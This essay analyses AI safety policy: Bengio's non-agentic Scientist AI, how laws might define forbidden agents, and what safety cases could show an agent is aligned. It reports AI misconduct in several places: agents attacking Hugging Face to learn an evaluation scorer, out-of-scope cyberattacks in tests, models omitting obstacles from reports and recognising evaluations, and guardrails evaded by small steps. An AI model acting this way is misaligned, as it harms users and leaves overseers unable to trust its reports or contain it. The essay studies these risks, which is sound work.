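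Most of the published work on Scientist AI is theory. The safety case reports no experiments, and it gives requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but no algorithm for it. LawZero also lists an experimental paper, which found that language models can recognise certain kinds of noise that researchers add to their internal activity. Developers use one of these, dropout, during training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained and behave differently. This is a good reason to want another kind of system, but the result is about existing models rather than Scientist AI. LawZero doesn't appear to have published a comparison between a trained Scientist AI and a frontier model, so nobody outside LawZero can say how well the design performs.

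Bengio nonetheless said in January 2026 that he was now very convinced that people can build AI systems without hidden goals, as Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports. He still wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. The two views are consistent if he thinks the solution exists but will arrive too late at the present pace.

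### The search for a drug

The first proposed use of Scientist AI is as a research aid. Suppose a team wants a drug that blocks an enzyme involved in a lung disease. The work might divide as follows:

| Step | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Estimates how likely each enzyme is to drive the disease, and explains why | Choose the disease and the enzyme |
| Find molecules | Estimates the strength, toxicity and ease of manufacture of each candidate | Set the limits on toxicity and cost |
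| Choose experiments | Proposes the most informative ones | Approve them or turn them down |
| Make and test | Nothing | Run the laboratory, or start machines that follow a fixed protocol |
| Interpret results | Updates the weights of its theories | Decide whether to continue |
| Run trials | Predicts side effects | Treat patients and answer to regulators |

Predictions can also guide the choice of experiments, the step that seems to need an agent most. Suppose a molecule reduces inflammation either by blocking the intended enzyme or by blocking a similar one, and the two theories are equally likely. The team could test the molecule in cells that lack the intended enzyme. If each theory predicts a different result with 90% confidence, the test will move the odds from 50:50 to 90:10, a gain of 0.53 bits of information out of a possible 1. Repeating the first test at a higher dose would add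 no information if both theories predict the same result. Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network to propose experiments with a high expected information gain. The network would learn from imagined outcomes, so training it would require no real experiments.

The agentic alternative is an "AI Scientist" attached to an automated laboratory, which generates hypotheses, runs experiments, processes the results and starts again. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, suggests that this could greatly accelerate discovery. Suppose a batch of molecules takes five days to make and test, and a person needs two more days to review the results and approve the next batch. Twenty rounds then take 140 days instead of 100. Drug development commonly takes ten years or more, much of it in trials, so the extra 40 days add about 1%.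 But if the drug would save 10,000 lives a year, a 40-day delay still means about 1,100 deaths.

Waiting for human approval slows research much more when each test is quick. A computer can run 200 ten-minute simulations in about 33 hours, but they would take 200 days if somebody had to approve one each day. People could sensibly approve simulations in bulk, since simulations affect nothing outside the computer. They can also automate the laboratory without giving an agent control of it. R&D World describes a company, Potato, where a language model proposes ideas while fixed software calculates volumes and controls the transfer of liquids. Potato's technology chief says that being 95% right about volumes can ruin a whole experiment. Bengio and colleagues would accept a narrow agent here too, such as one that operates the laboratory robot and has little knowledge of anything else.

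Drug research is a favourable case for non-agentic systems because its speed depends on how long cell experiments and patient trials take. The programmer with the broken login page would lose much more without an agent, since her tests take seconds.

### A guardrail for agents, and an adviser on building them

The second proposed use is to check what agents do. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action breaks any plausible reading of a safety rule, and block the action if that chance is too high. The 2026 version measures how much an output would raise the log-odds of harm compared with withholding it. An output that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% would add 2.3 to the log-odds, so a limit of 1 on the increase would block it.

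An agent could get around such a limit in small steps. A hundred actions that each added 0.1 to the log-odds of harm would all pass, but if their effects added up, they would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 96%. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest a total budget for risk, but leave the details to future work.

According to TRT World, Bengio told The Guardian that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the frontier companies while they use agents to speed up their research.

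The third use is to help scientists find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and how. Alignment researchers increasingly depend on the systems they study, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face attack. A non-agentic system with no stake in the answer would be valuable for this research even if it were slow.

### Whether it would stay a predictor

Gwern argued that good thinking requires choosing what to compute. Scientist AI makes many such choices when it searches for theories and when its Explainer picks which statements to consider. Bengio and colleagues reply that these choices are harmless when success means only a more accurate answer. Ordinary code outside the network can query a database or run a program, under rules people can inspect.

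This answers the claim that search implies a goal in the world, but is less convincing about tools, because gathering information can also do damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how a scorer worked. Bengio and colleagues would allow tools only to reduce error on the current question, and leave the design of a tool-using system to later work. Their rules also exclude training the predictor on the real-world results of its actions, so it would miss some of what agents can learn by trial and error.

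A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. If a trusted system gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, customers may stay calm and the bank may survive, but a forecast of 95% may lead them to withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Either forecast could therefore prove accurate, so a system designed only for accuracy has no basis for choosing between them, even though customers would be much worse off if the bank failed.

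The 2025 paper suggests asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes its incentive to steer events, but the forecast may be wrong once people see it. In the 2026 version, the outside code chooses between self-fulfilling answers by explicit criteria, such as the lower risk of harm. Somebody still has to set those criteria, and so decide what happens to the bank, but other people can read them.

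Consequence invariance only partly protects against steering. In one of the safety case's toy examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast changes the odds of each move. The condition stops a predictor from steering the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5, but it doesn't stop the predictor from steering the number towards zero, because the opposite of zero is also zero.

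A loop like Auto-GPT's would turn the predictor into an agent. The program lists possible actions a, picks the one with the highest

P(goal | the user does a)

and carries it out, then adds the result to the next question and repeats. Both papers acknowledge the danger, and Bengio and colleagues want guardrails, security and law to deal with it. The guardrail can refuse dangerous requests while LawZero controls the computers, but anyone who obtained the weights could delete it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the organisation is itself researching agentic extensions. An agent of this kind would have its goal written in readable code, which is an improvement on one whose goals are buried in its weights, but the safety case doesn't cover it.

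### Whether anyone would buy it

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that developers can't make AI docile just by wanting it to be, and that users and investors want agents anyway. Bengio agrees that this is true of current training methods, so he wants to replace them. According to Infobae, he also admits that most leading companies are still pursuing agents for quick profits and lower costs. But TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that he considers it a false choice to claim that AI's benefits require agents.

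He is probably right about much of medicine, where a careful prediction can save years of failed experiments. But in routine office work, someone who wants 500 invoices sent has little use for a calibrated probability that each one is correct, unless another system will send them.

LawZero's first product may avoid this problem. LawZero first aims to build a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, and it hopes to work with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere. Customers could buy the guardrail without giving up agents, so it is much easier to sell than a slower replacement. For the same reason, it would do little to reduce what companies give up by refraining from building agents, and by making agents safer to use it could increase demand for them. Scientist AI would have a better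 chance of replacing agents if the law banned the sale of the most capable ones, because customers would then compare it with a chatbot.

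## How a rule could define the systems it forbids

A law against the most capable agents must define which systems it forbids. A company needs to know whether its system is covered before it spends heavily on training, and an inspector who examines the finished system should reach the same conclusion. Researchers haven't agreed on a definition that lawmakers could copy. CSET's *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report on a 2024 workshop by a policy research centre at Georgetown University, instead describes characteristics that systems can have to different degrees. The question was still unsettled in 2026, when a University of Michigan working paper, *Agency in Humans and AI*, distinguished different kinds and levels of agency.

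### Agents that plan far ahead

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should stop developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. A Center for AI Policy interview with Michael Cohen from the same year defines a long-term planning agent as any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period.

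A company can apply much of this before training, because it chooses what to reward. In reinforcement learning the planning period often appears as a number in the code. Developers multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step that the agent has to wait for it, so the agent looks ahead roughly

1 / (1 − γ) steps

With γ = 0.99, an agent looks about 100 steps ahead, which is less than two minutes if it acts once a second and more than three months if it acts once a day. artint.info's *Agent Design Space*, a page from an AI textbook, gives the example of a doctor who orders a test and then chooses a treatment. The doctor plans over two stages whether the result takes an hour or a month. A law would have to set the limit in days, and the definition doesn't specify how many days count as "long".

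The word "designed" causes more trouble. A company might train a model only on tasks that take an hour, and a customer might add software that saves the model's notes and returns them to it each morning. The combined system could pursue a project for months, although nobody designed the model to do so.

Language models also fit the definition badly. In the interview Cohen calls them an "unholy hybrid" because developers train them with some reinforcement learning, but most of their strength comes from imitating human text. He would exempt pure imitators because he expects them to act no more competently than the people they imitate. That exemption might have covered a good deal in 2024, but it would cover hardly any frontier model now because companies have since added so much reinforcement learning.

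Cohen would ban long-term planning agents only from the level of capability at which they could escape human control. Regulators would estimate that level from a list of dangerous capabilities and the resources and training methods needed to produce them. He expects the ban to cover some harmless systems, but thinks that waiting for a more precise boundary would be worse.

The definition is attractive partly because a company can escape it by making its agent safer. Cohen has designed an agent that works with one person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it gets before the door opens. However intelligent it was, it would have no reason to plan for anything outside. Cohen admits that it would be inconvenient for some uses, because it couldn't interact with the outside world while it worked.

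### Experiments that reveal a goal

If the designer's intentions are a poor guide, an inspector could experiment on the system itself. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right shape to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

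Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now somebody changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. A mouse that wants cheese will start to choose left, and this change is the evidence of agency. An inspector could do much the same to a coding agent by swapping the functions of two of its tools, telling it so, and seeing whether it swaps them back in its plans.

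Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning run as an agent, but generally not the network it produces, because the network's parameters no longer change. Similarly, they count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. A statute that copied this definition would have the awkward effect of forbidding the training run but generally not the trained network. Current language models are a partial exception, since a good one can adapt to what it reads without any change to its parameters.

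In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes or no with a score. The score is how much better than a blind guess one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a particular goal. The prediction comes from an imaginary system that achieves the goal to some extent, chosen to best fit the real behaviour, and is otherwise as random as possible. For the mouse, a blind guess gives each direction a 50% chance. If the mouse always chooses right, supposing that it wants the cheese improves the prediction by one bit per choice. If it chooses right 90% of the time, the improvement is 0.53 bits, and if it chooses right half the time, there is no improvement.

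MacDermott and colleagues also have a version of their measure for when nobody knows the goal. An inspector would still need to limit which goals to try, because, as Shah pointed out, any behaviour fits some goal. Their algorithms are for Markov decision processes, models that list the possible situations and what each action leads to. Writing such a model is easy for three icy squares but hopeless for the internet.

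Both methods need a working system to experiment on, so a company can't use them to determine which systems it may start to train. They also don't measure danger. The mouse is an agent by the first definition, and a chess engine would score very high on the second, because assuming that it aims to win predicts its moves extremely well.

### A limit on actions in a row

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), by IBM researcher Takayuki Osogami, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take, whatever its goals. The developer would give the regulator a list of the actions the agent may take, a limit T on how many it may take before a person steps in, and evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions has very low risk. If there is enough evidence, the agent may take T actions. Nobody has to define a dangerous state of the world in advance, which would be very hard for a catastrophe that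 has never happened.

This is one of the easiest rules to apply, because the company sets the limit before release and the agent's log shows whether the agent stayed within it. The evidence that the agent is safe within that limit is weaker. An agent with 20 permitted actions has about ten trillion possible sequences of ten actions, so tests can cover only a tiny sample and may miss a rare dangerous sequence.

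The count also depends on what qualifies as an action. Osogami suggests counting only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, and leaving out the words an agent writes while it reasons. But an agent that writes a 5,000-line program and runs it might have taken only two actions. Osogami has careful supervision in mind, but a person who clicks "continue" after every 50 actions without reading anything would also restart the count.

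Osogami would count the actions of agents that work together as a single total, but he says he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would presumably have counted each agent's actions separately, since it didn't expect the agents to cooperate.

### Agency as a dial

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency inside the model and reducing it. They divide agency into three parts. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences from one task to another, independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking anyone, and goal persistence is how strongly it tends to continue when its first attempts fail.

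Their method borrows from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who trained simple programs called linear probes to read a chatbot's internal guesses about its user, such as age and education, and then changed those guesses. Boddy and Joseph would train probes on multi-step tasks that bring out each part of agency. One probe reads the current level, and another supplies a direction v in the model's internal values h. While the model runs, the software repeatedly makes the adjustment

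h ← h + α·v

and chooses α so that the reading moves to a target between −1 and 1. A regulator could set a low ceiling for agents that run power stations and a higher one for research assistants, and insurers could charge more for higher settings.

If this worked, it would come closest to measuring what the rule is about. Boddy and Joseph argue that it would be harder for a model to deceive a probe than a test of its answers. But they report no experiments and say the approach still needs empirical validation. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the dial, and the approach is useless before training because there is no model to probe yet.

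The scaffold is also a problem. Even if the probe shows that a model gives up easily, a few lines of ordinary code can make the combined system very persistent by sending the model the same goal again every time it stops.

### Three properties at once

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre worries most about systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. This criterion explains fairly well why many familiar systems seem acceptable. A self-driving car is autonomous but only drives, and a chatbot is general and intelligent but responds only when prompted. A company can tell roughly how autonomous and general a planned system will be, but it has to train the system to find out how intelligent it is.

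Aguirre treats creating and operating a "highly general, capable, and autonomous" system as an abnormally dangerous activity, for which the developer would face strict liability. Vague wording does less harm in a liability rule than in a ban, because a court can examine a particular system after something has gone wrong. The word "highly" gives little guidance to a company deciding whether to start a training run. Aguirre also wants a computation limit that an international agency could lower as algorithms improve.

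### Training compute

Computation is popular with lawmakers because a company can work it out before it buys the chips. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of trained values in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Osogami applies it to Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion values and learned from 15 trillion tokens, and gets about 4 × 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25.

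The compute figure doesn't show whether a model is an agent. It is also a worse guide to capability than it used to be. If better algorithms halved the compute needed every year, then after three years a model trained right at an unchanged limit would be as capable as one that had needed eight times the limit at the start. Cohen himself calls compute a crude proxy, and in 2024 he could say only that the right limit might be 10 to the power of twenty-something or perhaps thirty-something.

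Much of an agent's ability now comes from computation after training, when it reasons and tries alternatives. Counting this computation too would be difficult. Osogami points out that an agent can save results from one run to use in another, and that many copies can work on a problem at once. A developer can also let a model search at length for a good series of steps, then train it to produce that series immediately. Later runs use very little computation but keep most of the benefit.

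### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring the results of training instead of its inputs. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests that companies agree not to pass limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they can better understand and monitor their models.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to the n tokens that actually came next, then

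log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e raised to that number. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so it is about as uncertain as somebody choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 has a log-perplexity of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5.

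On OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76, and would be around 50% in the range where he expects the further abilities. Because small changes in the score accompany such large changes in ability, a limit based on this score would have to be precise. Pachocki also says nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

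A developer can watch the score during training and stop at a limit, and an inspector can run the finished model on the same text. Comparing companies is harder because, according to Mint's *Explained*, scores are comparable only on the same text split into tokens the same way. Two equally good predictors could score 0.8 and 0.6 because one's tokens average four bytes and the other's average three. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested reporting bits per byte, which would remove that difference.

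The choice of text matters too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify the scores because OpenAI tested on its own internal code. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same text and got 0.819, so companies can share a test if they want to. They couldn't publish the text, though, because a model trained on it would get a misleadingly good score.

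Perplexity's worst defect as the basis for a rule about agents is that it misses most of what turns a model into a good agent. Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't reflect the gains from written reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. In that time, OpenAI's models went from performing poorly in Auto-GPT to finishing software tasks that take a person hours. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

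Mowshowitz still considers it a useful measure, and it improves on compute by accounting for better algorithms. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders now favour it "alongside other evaluations", but they don't say where the first limit should be, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

### Four systems compared

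Suppose the chat model below is a frontier model, and the coding and research agents are the same model in different scaffolds. The limit of 200 actions is an illustration, and several entries are estimates because nobody has run the test.

| Measure | Chess engine | Chat model without tools | Same model in a coding scaffold | Same model as a months-long research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning agent | No, it plans within one game | Probably not | Unclear, since a job takes hours | Yes in practice, perhaps not by design |
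| Adapts if its actions have new effects | Yes, if its search gets the new rules | Its advice may | Yes | Yes |
| Goal-directedness score | Very high, for winning | Probably low | High, for passing tests | Depends on the goal tested |
| More than 200 actions in a row | No | No | On long jobs | Yes |
| Agency reading from probes | No language model to probe | Perhaps low | Perhaps higher | Perhaps high |
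| Autonomous, general and intelligent | No, it isn't general | No, it isn't autonomous | Borderline | Yes |
| More than 10^25 training operations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity limit | Doesn't apply | Same score | Same score | Same score |

The measures give conflicting results for the chess engine, which is harmless but has a very clear goal. The conflict over the chat model is more serious. Compute and perplexity don't distinguish it from the research agent, because they measure the trained model, which is the same in both systems. The action limit easily separates the two, but a customer can turn the chat model into the research agent in an afternoon with a free scaffold.

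### Training, the finished model or its use

A rule about training applies early in development, and only to the few companies that can afford frontier training runs. If it relies on compute or perplexity alone, it also forbids the best chat models, which the proposal to refrain is supposed to leave legal. A rule based on what the company trains the model to do could work better. Training on thousands of long tasks with tools and a reward at the end is a strong sign that a company is building an agent, and the company knows about these tasks before training starts. But a model without such training may still work as an agent, as GPT-4 did, though badly, when early programs ran it in a loop.

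A rule about use would leave chat models alone and restrict only the scaffold, the tools and the number of actions. Such a rule is reasonable while a company runs the model on its own computers, but not once it has published the weights. A company could also easily break it in its own laboratory.

The remaining option is for a regulator to test how long and how well the finished model works in the best scaffold available. The result comes only after training, when the dangerous system may already exist, though a company can reduce this problem by testing partly trained versions. The result can also go out of date. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, so a model just under a limit today could be over it next month without more training. The limit would therefore need a safety margin, and the regulator would have to repeat the test as scaffolds improve.

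The most workable rule would probably use compute to decide which companies must report their plans, and the finished model's abilities in a good scaffold to decide what they may build. A model over the ability limit might still be allowed to answer questions on the company's own computers, without tools. Publishing its weights would have to count as releasing an agent, even if the company had offered it only as a chatbot. This would seriously hurt the researchers and small firms that rely on open models, but otherwise anyone could get around the ban by downloading a chatbot's weights and adding a loop.

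## What would count as showing that an agent is aligned

Under the proposal to refrain, a company may build an agent once somebody has shown that the agent is aligned, so a law based on the proposal would have to say what counts as showing this. The law could require that the agent pass a week of tests, or that mathematicians prove a theorem about it. A weak standard would let companies continue much as they do now, while a standard that nobody could meet would make the pause a permanent ban.

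### Who proves what, and to whom

Several dangerous industries already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI company could write one. The developer has to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below some threshold, for example 0.1%. An evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, decides whether to accept the argument. Extending the period requires a new assessment, and the evaluator should withdraw permission if new evidence undermines the case.

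A 0.1% threshold is less strict than it sounds. A catastrophe here could mean thousands of deaths. If five companies each released ten systems a year that only just met the threshold, and the risks were independent, each year's releases would have about a 5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes, as in aviation.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to development as well as release, and counts design, training and fine-tuning as development. This scope suits the proposal to refrain, which also covers systems a company never sells.

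A company's own safety case tends to omit dangers that the company hasn't thought of. After the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed that safety cases become "risk cases", so that evaluators would focus on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose that evaluators consider both a safety case and a risk case, with outside experts writing the risk case. AI companies have mostly judged themselves. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, which compares the companies' plans in 2025, the reviewers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were internal councils, advisory groups and boards.

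The hardest part to settle is the claim itself. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Alignment is a broader claim, because it extends to situations nobody tested. To make it checkable, somebody has to break it into smaller claims. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, agreed in November 2026 to assess four of these at OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

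- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

An agent could satisfy all four and still be badly aligned in more ordinary ways, for example by regularly telling users that a half-finished job is done.

### Four kinds of argument, one of them about alignment

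Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for safety into four kinds, which they illustrate with reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond: the robber is an infant, the robber is in jail, the robber is honest, or the head of the security service says the diamond is safe.

| Argument | What the company claims | What accepting it does to the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | Turns it into a capability threshold |
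| Control | The system couldn't get past its restrictions | Turns it into a rule about containment |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't | Keeps it a requirement for alignment |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers say that the system is safe | Moves it to the advisers |

To argue that a system is unable to cause a disaster, a team of experts lists the ways it might do so and designs harmless tasks that require the same skills. One task might be opening an account on an online labour market without help, which is a small part of surviving and earning money on the internet. The team then trains the system on these tasks, in case it has an ability that ordinary questions don't reveal. If it still fails by a wide margin, it probably couldn't cause a disaster either. The margin needs to be wide because the team is unlikely to find the best scaffold.

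Clymer and colleagues consider this a strong argument, but only for fairly weak systems. Any system that could automate half the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. In some fields, companies are already losing the ability to make this argument. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both models it released in November 2026 meet its highest threshold for cybersecurity, Critical.

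A company makes a control argument by showing that a system would fail to cause harm even if it tried as hard as it could. The great advantage is that nobody needs to know the system's aims, but this also means that a company could make the argument for a system it knew to be hostile. OpenAI depends heavily on control during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models look for ways out of containment. The attack on Hugging Face shows that a company can be wrong about its own containment. A control argument also fails once somebody steals or publishes the weights.

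Deferring to an adviser about whether an agent is aligned only postpones the question, since somebody must first show that the adviser is trustworthy. Deference could still be useful if people showed that one system, such as a non-agentic predictor, was trustworthy and then used it to judge others.

A strict version of the proposal would accept only a trustworthiness argument, which Clymer and colleagues think will probably require fundamental research advances for advanced systems. But a strict ban on building agents would also stop some of the research needed to lift it, because that research involves observing how agents behave. A more workable rule would accept a control argument for a few agents in closed laboratories, and require a trustworthiness argument before anyone put them to work. The rule would have to count the company's own AI research as work, or the exception would allow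 the internal use that the proposal most needs to restrict.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an inspector gives an agent n independent tasks and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The inspector can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible solves

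(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.1%. At a million tasks a day, that would mean 1,000 failures a day. Most might be trivial, but if one in 10,000 did serious harm, that would happen about every ten days.

Testing for catastrophes takes far more trials. At a million tasks a day, keeping the chance of a catastrophe below 0.1% over a year requires a chance per task below about three in a trillion. Showing this by testing alone would take about 1.1 trillion trials without a catastrophe, or about 3,000 years at a million trials a day.

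Engineers face the same problem with cars, because there are far more on the road than anyone can test thoroughly. They test the parts separately and build in redundancy, such as an independent brake on each wheel, so that one snapped cable doesn't cause a crash. Clymer and colleagues suggest something similar for agents, with other models, called watchdogs, checking an agent's actions. Suppose the agent attempts something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, and each of two watchdogs misses 1% of such attempts. If the misses are independent, an attempt gets past both watchdogs once in 100 million tasks. An inspector can check each of those three rates with a manageable number of trials. But if both watchdogs miss the same 1%, perhaps because they learned from similar data, an attempt gets past them once in a million tasks.

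### How real use differs from the tests

The formula treats every trial as a random draw from the work the agent will do, but actual tests are rarely random draws. An inspector might produce 3,000 tests by making 100 small changes to each of 30 situations. If the agent handles all versions of a situation the same way, the inspector effectively has only 30 trials, and the failure rate could be nearly 10%.

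Failures can also happen at the same time. An average failure rate of 0.1% might mean 1,000 scattered failures a day, or one day in about three years when all million tasks fail. If the inspector tested for an afternoon and found no failures, he would learn almost nothing about the second possibility. The Hugging Face attack was much closer to the second case, since hundreds of agents joined it at about the same time.

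The largest problem is that conditions in deployment differ from those in testing. Clymer and colleagues describe several kinds of system that would do well in tests and badly afterwards. One learns to please the people who grade it, which works until the tasks are too hard for people to grade. Another has preferences that drift too slowly to show up in a short test. A third behaves well when testers make modest attempts to talk it into misbehaving, but misbehaves when thousands of users try harder.

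Small differences in the wording of instructions can change how often an agent fails. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports on simulated cybersecurity exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which GPT-6 Astra completed a full attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when the researchers stated that anything not listed was off limits. Users can therefore reduce such failures by writing careful instructions, but an inspector can't measure a single failure rate for Astra that holds however requests are phrased.

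A company can catch some of these changes by releasing a system in stages, first to a few users or for short jobs, and watching the failure rate at each stage. This works when failures rise gradually, but it gives no warning of a system that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave, or of many copies that fail together for the first time.

### Whether anyone can test a capable planner

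Cohen and colleagues think the problem is worse for long-term planning agents. They argue that a sufficiently capable one has an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this. A test is dangerous if it gives the agent a real chance to escape control. If it doesn't, the agent may recognise this and behave well, so the result is uninformative. They base their proposed legal ban on this argument, and in their abstract they ask lawmakers to plan for AI systems that nobody can safely test. *Position* (2025), which describes the same dilemma, compares the agent to a person at a job interview.

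The argument applies only if the agent has an aim that it would be penalised for showing, can tell a test from real work, and can behave well until the test is over. Under those conditions, an inspector who can observe only behaviour learns very little from a pass. Suppose 10% of the agents that a company's methods produce have a hidden harmful aim, and all the others pass the test. If agents with a hidden aim pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that this agent has one from 10% to about 9.5%. If they pass only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. A failed test is much more informative in both cases, because only agents with a hidden aim fail.

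Today's agents don't fully meet these conditions. The Hugging Face agents broke the rules of an evaluation even though they knew they were in one, so tests can evidently uncover bad conduct in current systems. For future systems, there are at least two ways to weaken the dilemma.

One approach is to make tests look exactly like real work, for example by building them from records of actual jobs. An agent that can't tell the difference has to treat every job as a possible test, so it may behave well on all of them whatever its aims are. Its conduct would then be safe even if it weren't aligned, which might be good enough for a long time. But this depends on the agent never meeting an opportunity that is obviously real. The method is weakest for high-stakes opportunities, because no inspector can give an agent genuine control of a data centre as a test.

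Another approach is to look inside the model. In 2024 Anthropic sketched what a safety case might look like for models able to undermine their own evaluations. In one sketch, researchers find internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as deception or a secret plan. They check that the same patterns appear in models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. They then run an evaluation twice, altering the model's internal state so that it treats one run as a test and the other as unmonitored use. If the model behaves equally well in both, its good behaviour probably doesn't depend on believing it is being tested.

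This is a clever answer to the dilemma, but all the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical, and Anthropic concluded that none of its three sketches fully succeeds. Models that researchers train to misbehave may also differ from those that come to misbehave by accident. Cohen and colleagues are right that nobody has a reliable test for a capable deceiver. They have shown less clearly where the necessary level of capability lies, and their proposed ban depends on a regulator identifying that level before a company reaches it.

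### What current tests have found

Recent models are moving in the direction that worries Cohen and colleagues. OpenAI's November system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. The two models got similar results on most alignment tests, although the newer one was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognises tests more often should find it easier to look good. He may well be right, but the scores alone can't show whether he is.

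Models have also become harder to monitor. Companies read a model's written reasoning partly to detect bad intentions before the model acts on them, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less reliable for this than its predecessor's. Pachocki said at the launch that progress in intelligence doesn't guarantee progress in alignment (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

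Yet Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on several broad safety tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it produced about half as many warnings of serious misalignment, according to Financial Express. Astra may misbehave less, or the monitors may catch less of its misbehavior. If they caught 80% of Sol's bad actions but only 40% of Astra's, for example, warnings would halve with no improvement in conduct. These percentages are hypothetical, and the real effect is probably smaller because OpenAI's monitors look at actions as well as reasoning. An inspector would still need to measure how well the monitors work before treating fewer warnings as evidence of better behavior.

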